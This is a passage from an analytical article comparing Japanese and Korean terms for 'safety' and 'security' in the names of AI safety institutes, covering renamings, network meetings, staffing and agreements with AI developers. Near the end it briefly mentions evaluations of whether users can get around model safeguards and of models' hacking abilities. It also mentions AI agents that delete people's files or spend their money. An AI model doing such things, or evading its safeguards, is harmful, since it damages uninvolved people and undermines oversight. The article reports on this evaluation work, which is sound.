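|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | *AI anzen-sei samitto* | *AI anjeonseong jeongsang hoeui* |
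| AI safety institutes | *AI sēfuti insutityūto* | *AI anjeon yeonguso* |
| secure (in "safe, secure and trustworthy") | *anshin* | *boanseong* |
| research security | *kenkyū anzen-sei* | *yeongu boan* |

The Japanese phrase in the last row looks like a mistake. "Research security" usually means protecting research from spies and thieves, which the Korean *yeongu boan* conveys. The Japanese phrase means "research safety", which more naturally suggests avoiding laboratory accidents.

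The second row complicates the theory that Japanese officials wrote "AI Safety Institute" in katakana because they took it for a proper name. The declaration uses the phrase as a lower-case plural for any country's institute, including ones that did not exist yet, and the translators still wrote it in katakana. They may have reused the name of the Tokyo institute, which was then three months old. Either way, the katakana phrase had become the government's ordinary term for this kind of body.

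Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement in Seoul the next day. In the Japanese version, *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024), they affirm that the institutes have a role of their own in improving the world's understanding of AI *anzen-sei* and *sekyuriti*, so governments already expected an "AI safety institute" to know about security. The translators paired *anzen-sei* with *sekyuriti* in two paragraphs and with *anshin* in two others, although they were probably translating the same English phrase.

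### Joining the network

The network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States in the chair. American officials listed the ten members by country in a fact sheet on the launch (2024) from NIST, America's standards institute. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the EU, as IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) points out, while Kenya was a newcomer. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.)

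South Korea's institute opened on 27 November, a week after the meeting began. The country had already promised $1.8 million a year for four years for research on detecting and preventing harmful AI-generated content, through what the Americans called the "ROK AISI program". Its partners had accepted a government that had a plan and a budget but did not yet have an institute.

Several other members had no body called an AI safety institute either. The EU had an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, another American think tank. Australia's National AI Centre was going to write safety standards, 유 and colleagues reported that summer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) allowed for this by describing the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Membership depended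 on what a body did, so the way Japan and South Korea wrote "safety" at home did not affect theirs.

The network's members took an interest in the language abilities of the AI systems they tested, rather than in the institutes' names. Their mission statement recognises "cultural and linguistic diversity". The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint exercise, which tested the general academic knowledge, tendency to make things up and multilingual abilities of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. According to Murakami, Japan's institute went on to lead the network's joint testing.

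### Where the original names show through

The OECD puts the Korean institute's name in hangul at the head of its database entry, under "Name in original language". Readers who don't know Korean won't learn anything about *anjeon* from the hangul. In its summary of the AI Basic Act on the same website, the OECD calls the body an "AI Safety Institute", as the science ministry does in its English list of the act's articles.

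Korea AISI uses a more literal translation on its own website. Its English home page has "AI Safety Institute" at the top, but below that the institute describes itself as "A global AI Safety Research Institute". The word "Research" comes from *yeonguso*. On its introductory page, it also refers to its counterparts, including the Japanese one, as "AI safety research institutes".

The Japanese institute would probably not describe itself that way. In December 2024, Hiramoto told members of SC 42, the international standards committee on AI, in his English slides that "AISI is not an R&D organization". He had reason to say so, because "institute" in English can mean either a laboratory or an office. The line is missing from the English slides of July 2026, which list an "Evaluation & Research Team" as one of the secretariat's three teams. The other two deal with planning and with security.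 None has "safety" in its English name, although one is called the *Anzen Kenshō Gurūpu* ("safety verification group") in Japanese.

In Chinese, the two names should be the same, something like *réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ* (人工智能安全研究所, "AI safety research institute"). Chinese has no katakana, so a writer would normally translate *sēfuti* as *ānquán* (安全), which is also the counterpart of *anjeon*. This is a prediction from the vocabulary, not a record of what Chinese officials write. If it is right, the Chinese name is less specific than the English one, because *ānquán* covers security as well as safety.

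### What analysts compare

Foreign analysts have mostly treated the institutes as examples of one type. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote for the San Francisco meeting, listed the members by country. IAPS used "AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) and similar institutions" to cover all of them. The Atlantic Council named Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore as countries that had set up "AI safety institutes". No known foreign study bases its view of either mandate on the Japanese or Korean word for safety, and analysts who work from English would have had no reason to consider it.

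유 and colleagues did read the Japanese documents, which makes their comparison a better test. They describe the British institute as concentrating on testing advanced models and building its capacity to do so, and say the American one was to set technical standards with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. For Japan, they reproduce a chart of the committees and the five planned teams, and mention that the host agency, IPA, also evaluates and certifies the security of IT products. They list the Japanese tasks with their due months, including a draft red-teaming protocol due in August 2024, but draw no conclusion from the katakana in the institute's name.

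The Korean word for "institute", *yeonguso*, may have slightly affected how 유 and colleagues describe the work. The Japanese government described the first two tasks with *kentō*, "examining", and 유 and colleagues keep this in their table as *geomto* (검토), the Korean word with the same characters. But the sentence introducing the table calls the tasks *josa* and *yeongu*, "surveys and research". It sounds natural in Korean for a *yeonguso* to do *yeongu*. The sentence could just as well be a loose summary, and the table is accurate, but this is the only sign in these comparisons of a translated name affecting the description of the work.

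Korean politicians have compared the institutes by size. In September 2026 the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly's science committee, released figures on them. 김 (2026) reported the figures in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* ("Major countries strengthen AI risk verification… South Korea has only six safety evaluators").

| Country | Staff, as reported | Planned staff | Budget in won |
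|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | not given | 8.9 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | over 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Britain | about 200 in total, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 121.6 billion |

The staff comparison is unfair to South Korea because the six are the technical evaluators in one office, while the British 200 are the entire staff. About 30 of the Korean institute's researchers attended a single workshop in January 2026, so it may be close to the size of Japan's institute when staff are counted the same way. The funding gap is harder to dismiss, as is the fact that the Korean institute has only five servers for running AI models, two of them rented.

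Lee wanted the AI Basic Act amended to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring, so that the country could build a system for AI *anbo* (national security). He saw nothing odd in giving this job to an institute for *anjeon* (safety). The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told the same reporter that each country's *AI anjeon yeonguso* would matter more as governments decide whether to restrict models. Kim still used this generic Korean term for all the institutes, including those that had dropped "safety" from their English names.

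### Agreements and joint work

The United States and Japan promised to cooperate on AI safety research in a joint statement of 27 February 2024, cited by 유 and colleagues. J-AISI had been established thirteen days earlier. The first product was a "crosswalk", a document matching the provisions of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business to those of NIST's risk management framework. The first part, released on 30 April 2024, covered terminology, and the second, released on 18 September, covered contents.

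The crosswalk is the clearest case of a foreign government examining Japan's vocabulary for AI, but the Tokyo institute's name had no bearing on it. The Americans and Japanese were matching terms in guidance for companies so that they could more easily follow both sets of rules.

According to 유 and colleagues, Britain's early agreements were with the United States, Canada and France. The American agreement covered joint model testing and staff exchanges, and the Canadian one also covered shared computing power. J-AISI and Singapore have jointly hosted a side event to a meeting of the network, and J-AISI's English slides list the event under the two abbreviations.

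South Korea's dealings with the United States went further into security. In January 2026, following an August 2025 workshop at Livermore, the State Department ran a four-day exchange at the Korean institute's offices in Pangyo on how AI could help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eleven Americans attended from the State Department, two national laboratories and the institute's American counterpart, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The participants concentrated on biology, where they thought the combination of AI and biotechnology could endanger global security.

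The headline of the institute's Korean notice calls the subject of the exchange *AI anbo* ("AI national security"), although the institute's own name, in the same headline, contains *anjeon* ("safety"). The State Department apparently chose the institute for what its staff could do. If it had taken "safety" to mean accidents and unfair decisions, it would have looked for another partner, such as one of the several South Korean organizations with *boan* ("security") or *anbo* in their names.

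### What Japan and South Korea call each other

Neither country uses the other's name for its institute. Korean writers translate both into Korean, and Japanese writers spell both out from English.

| Who is writing | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute about itself, at home | *AI sēfuti insutityūto* | *ingong jineung anjeon yeonguso* |
| Each institute about itself, in English | Japan AI Safety Institute | Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
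| 유 and colleagues, in Korean | *AI anjeon yeonguso* | *AI anjeon yeonguso* |
| 春夏冬, in the text of a Japanese article | *AI sēfuti insutityūto* | *AI sēfuti insutityūto* |
| 春夏冬, in the headline | *AI anzen kikan* | *AI anzen kikan* |

Koreans call the Tokyo institute *AI anjeon yeonguso*. This matches, character for character, *AI anzen kenkyūjo*, the name Japan's ruling party proposed in December 2023 but which the institute was not given. In Japanese, the Korean institute's name consists of English words written in katakana, although its Korean name can be written directly in Chinese characters.

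The Japanese article in the table is about the two institutes' first joint technical workshop, on 8 and 9 October 2026. Contact between the governments on AI had already been growing, and their foreign ministries held a first working-level meeting on it in Tokyo that February, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But J-AISI's published list of international activities since November 2024 had consisted of work with the network, conferences, and memoranda with two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the workshop was J-AISI's first engineer-level meeting with the Korean institute.

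Thirty researchers and engineers took part in the workshop. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese described trials with healthcare and robotics businesses, work on data, and work on certifying that systems meet a standard. On the second day, the Japanese explained their benchmark project, and the two sides discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. The Koreans then introduced their red-teaming of models that handle more than text, in a session on AI security. 春夏冬 uses *sekyuriti* for that session and *anzen-sei* for the subject of the whole workshop.

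The institutes said they aimed to prepare for regular exchanges of information. They announced no agreement or plan for next steps.

In the text, 春夏冬 introduces both bodies by the katakana name and then mostly writes AISI. The headline uses *AI anzen kikan* (AI安全機関), "AI safety bodies", and the same site uses the phrase in headlines about J-AISI alone. *Kikan* is an ordinary word for an organisation and doesn't imply research. The phrase is six characters long, compared with seventeen for the official name, and a reader who has never heard of the institute can understand it. The founders could have chosen a similar name, with *anzen* but without *kenkyūjo*.

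J-AISI published its own notice of the workshop on 16 October. Its title used *Nikkan AISI* (日韓AISI), "the Japanese and Korean AISIs", which is correct for both institutes and contains no word for safety in any language.

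## The two names after Britain and America dropped “safety”, 2025 to 2026

Japan gave its institute the same name as the British and American ones, but within sixteen months both of those had new names. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned his country's institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

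The two governments gave different reasons. In a letter of 24 February to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In his statement of the same day, repeated in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he paired national security with protecting citizens from crime. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, interpreted the American change as a shift from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

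Translators could handle "standards" and "innovation" easily. "Security" was harder, especially in Korean.

### Boan or anbo?

The two Korean candidates, *boan* (보안, protection against intrusion and leaks) and *anbo* (안보, national security), are the same two syllables in reverse order. Neither word covers all of Kyle's examples. Biological weapons are a matter of *anbo*, and cyberattacks could be either, depending on the target. Fraud and child sexual abuse have little to do with *anbo*, though some Korean researchers had counted similar crimes among *boan* threats.

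Specialists would probably prefer *boan*. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that experts agree "AI security" means protecting models from hacking, data breaches and poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from). That is close to the ordinary meaning of *boan*. Kyle was more worried about people using a model to harm others, so *anbo* is the better translation for at least half of his list.

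김, a reporter at the news site ZDNet Korea, has used both names. On 28 September 2026, 김 called the British body the *AI anbo yeonguso* (AI안보연구소) and said it assesses risks to national security and public safety. On 13 October, 김 called it the *AI boan yeonguso* (AI 보안연구소). Each article uses one name throughout, so a typo is unlikely, but neither gives a reason for the choice.

Another Korean reporter kept the old word. In June, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) used *AI anjeon yeonguso* for the American, British and Japanese institutes together, although the first two had dropped "safety" from their names.

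Korea AISI took the simpler approach of keeping the abbreviation "British AISI", which still worked because "security" begins with the same letter as "safety". Its 2025 slides on developments abroad listed "British AISI name change" (영국 AISI 명칭 변경) without giving the new name. A year later, the institute again wrote "British AISI" in *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), a notice about its translation of an international report on AI safety. The notice also says that the translators had paid particular attention to consistent terminology.

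| Date | Writer | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Korea AISI | AISI | not named |
| March 2026 | Korea AISI | AISI | not named |
| June 2026 | 박 | *AI anjeon yeonguso* | *AI anjeon yeonguso* |
| September 2026 | 김 | *AI anbo yeonguso* | *AI pyojun hyeoksin senteo* |
| October 2026 | 김 | *AI boan yeonguso* | *AI pyojun hyeoksin senteo* |

Neither *boan* nor *anbo* has prevailed in these texts, but the texts are too few to show what most Korean newspapers write, and two are by the same person. The American name was easy for 김 to translate. *Pyojun* means "standard", *hyeoksin* means "innovation", and *senteo* is the English word "centre". The Korean name omits only the "and", so a reader could take it to mean a centre for innovation in standards.

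Korean translators have also used *anjeon* for "secure". In 2023, agencies from 18 countries issued a guideline on secure AI development. A Korean version, *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침* (2024), is on the website of Australia's cybersecurity agency. The Korean title describes the systems as *anjeonhan*, the adjective from *anjeon*, while the first paragraph uses *boan* in the names of the British and American cybersecurity agencies. A Korean translator could therefore have defended keeping *anjeon* for the renamed British institute, but readers would not have noticed that the name had changed.

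### The Japanese options

Japanese writers had an easier choice, because they could spell the new British name by sound, as officials had spelled the old one, and only replace *sēfuti* with *sekyuriti*. The result, *AI sekyuriti insutityūto*, would keep much of the English name's vagueness, since *sekyuriti* can mean national security as well as computer security.

The alternative, *anzen hoshō*, would make the connection with national security clear and would not cover fraud. It would also put *anzen*, the Japanese word for "safety", into the name when the British were removing the English word from theirs.

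No official Japanese version of either new name has been found, so it is unclear which word prevailed. In its July 2026 overview slides, AISI Japan refers to its British and American partners only by country.

After the renamings, the Tokyo institute still had a katakana version of the title that Britain and America had introduced and then dropped. Other governments still used the title, which made this less awkward. Australia was just setting up its own AI Safety Institute, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced an agreement between that body and the British AI Security Institute, despite their different names.

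### The network's new name

The international network of institutes kept "safety" in its name for most of 2025. Its members discussed changing the name at a meeting in Canada that summer, after Britain and America had renamed their institutes, but some objected and the proposal failed. Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of Korea AISI, described the discussion to Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. It is not known which members objected, so the episode isn't evidence that Japan or South Korea defended the word.

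The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed at their next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025, to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is dated 9 December and places the talks in the previous week. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's statement to Monday 8 December.

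*Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Britain led the calls for a new name. Kim told Yoo that the members mainly wanted to update their priorities to reflect how rapidly AI had changed since they founded the network. Although he defended removing "safety" from the network's name, he also said that his institute was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan".

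The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", so translators need not choose between *boan* and *anbo*. But AISI Japan does not appear to have adopted it. A July 2026 slide from the institute still calls the group the *AISI kokusai nettowāku* (AISI国際ネットワーク, "AISI international network"), the label it also uses in a November 2024 entry in its list of international activities, *活動(International)*. The slide describes Britain as the present coordinator, a role that dates from the San Diego meeting, so the staff had not simply forgotten to update it. They probably found the old label more convenient.

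The Korean institute is not known to have used the new name in Korean. In October 2026, 김 described the group as an international cooperation network for evaluating AI *anjeon*, which combines "safety" from the old name with "evaluation" from the new one.

OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a database entry updated in late July, also still uses the old name, International Network of AI Safety Institutes. (It dates the British renaming to January 2025, a month too early.) UK AISI (2026) shortens the new name to NAAIMES and adds the old one as an explanation. Japanese officials who write "AISI international network" don't need to add an explanation.

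### Did either government consider a new name?

There is no known proposal to rename either institute. South Korean lawmakers had a good opportunity to rename theirs on 30 December 2025, when the National Assembly passed the first amendment to the AI Basic Act, which combined nine bills. According to MLex (2025), the amendment wrote the new name of the president's AI committee into law and provided for a national AI research institute.

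Lawmakers revised the act ten months after the British announcement. They changed the name of one AI body in it but not the institute's, as the Ministry of Science and ICT's list of articles shows. Somebody may have raised the question of renaming the institute in private. Changing its name would now require another amendment. The lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon has called for an amendment, but his aim is to make the institute legally independent, as 김 reported in October 2026.

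In Japan, the name stayed in use on occasions when someone might have suggested a new one. The ruling party used the katakana name in its proposal of December 2025, ten months after Britain dropped the English original. In May 2026, Murakami, the institute's director, announced a review of its mission under the existing name, which also appears on the cover of the July overview slides.

The Japanese government kept *sēfuti insutityūto* even though it dropped loanwords from the name of another body. In the July 2026 slides, the successor to the Cabinet's *saibā sekyuriti sentā* is the *Kokka Saibā Tōkatsu-shitsu* (国家サイバー統括室), roughly "national cyber coordination office", which keeps *saibā* but not *sekyuriti* or *sentā*.

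Both governments also had less reason than Britain to change. Kyle wanted a name that matched work on weapons, hacking and crime. In South Korea, the statutory meaning of *anjeon* already covered much of that work, and J-AISI's definition of *AI sēfuti* already included *sekyuriti*. This doesn't show whether anyone in either government reasoned this way.

### Japan's plan and law revisions

Cyberattacks became more prominent in Japan's AI policy during 2026. The government had drawn up an AI Basic Plan in December 2025, under an AI law enacted that May, but it released a draft revision six months later because the technology was advancing so fast. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a report by the news agency Jiji Press, the draft emphasises the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos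 in mind. The government also promised closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, and support for technology that detects AI-generated content.

J-AISI was already cooperating with developers in this way. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026, a few weeks before the draft appeared.

The Japanese government can already investigate companies that provide AI services and give them guidance, but critics consider these powers weak. On 27 November 2026 its AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would revise the AI law to strengthen these powers and introduce penalties. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, a duty apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government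 still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet.

Neither news report mentions J-AISI, so there is no sign so far that the plan or the bill would change its name or role. The bill could still create work for J-AISI, which already writes evaluation methods, because if companies must prevent cyberattacks, someone will have to judge whether their measures are good enough. The government could also give that job to the new cyber office or a ministry.

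The proposed duty does not fit neatly under *sekyuriti*, which J-AISI's guide uses for attacks on an AI system. The government is worried about attacks that use AI against other people's computers. The guide comes closer to covering these under *anzen-sei* and in its newer advice on AI agents. J-AISI could therefore take on the work without a new term, but it would have to explain which existing term applied.

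### The OpenAI agreement in Korea

Korea AISI signed its own agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after J-AISI. The headline of 박's article says OpenAI is extending its cooperation with South Korea from *boan* to *anjeon*, with *anjeon* in quotation marks. This wording treats the two as separate subjects and places the agreement under *anjeon*.

The institute and OpenAI agreed to share methods and benchmarks for evaluating safety in specific high-risk fields. They also agreed to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society, and to work towards methods that other countries could use. The agreement extended an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the science ministry.

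*Anjeon* and security overlap most in high-risk fields. In September, 김 reported that the Korean institute's six technical evaluators test whether advanced models can help with hacking or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around the developer's safeguards. Two weeks later, 김 described the British institute's tests in nearly the same terms, adding chemical dangers. CAISI tested a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for the same three things in July. These descriptions all come from one reporter, who may have made the tests sound more alike than they are, but institutes named for *anjeon*, security and standards were looking for the same abilities.

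박 also expected the agreement to help with the AI Basic Act. Under the Act, some of a developer's duties depend on whether it used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. No model had yet triggered those duties, but the government can't check the number of operations without help from the companies that train the models.

### The director's interview of November 2026

In an interview with 김 on 19 November 2026, eight days before the institute's second anniversary, Kim said that evaluations of *anjeon* were changing because AI agents now act as well as answer questions. Evaluators have to watch an agent use tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task.

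The main example was the risk of cyberattack. Giving a model separate *boan* problems to solve is no longer enough. Evaluators need to see whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target, which takes longer and uses more computing power. They are testing *boan* for the sake of *anjeon*, which a Korean reader would not find odd.

But Kim spent much of the interview on harms that have little to do with security in any sense. The national university entrance exam took place that day, and he worried that candidates could cheat with AI glasses at the expense of honest ones. He also mentioned AI that gets teenagers addicted, and was concerned about people who never use AI but are harmed when someone else's agent deletes a file or spends money. The institute planned to open a website, perhaps early in 2027, where the public could report such problems and get information or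 a referral to the right agency. A group of 80 volunteers had started reporting errors and risks a week earlier.

Kyle had given his institute a name that stressed weapons and crime. Kim was adding complaints from the public to the work of an institute that also tested for hacking, and the word *anjeon* covered both. The exam example fits the statutory definition only under the clause about trust.

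The broad word gave the institute little power. Kim said it supplies evidence but does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions. The institute also cannot require developers to show it a model before release. Five months after the OpenAI agreement, Kim named access before release as the main unsolved problem, and said that companies do not give access just because evaluators want it. The British institute, by contrast, receives new models from the leading developers before release.

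Kim hopes that South Korea's position between the great powers will give the institute a larger role. If the United States and China cannot inspect each other's most important models, a third country might do it for them. He told 김 in October that South Korea would volunteer. In August he had told the British that he wanted to take part in joint evaluations by every country's *AI anjeon yeonguso*. The idea is at an early stage, and other governments would have to trust the results. It would involve an institute named for *anjeon* in a dispute over national security without changing the institute's name.
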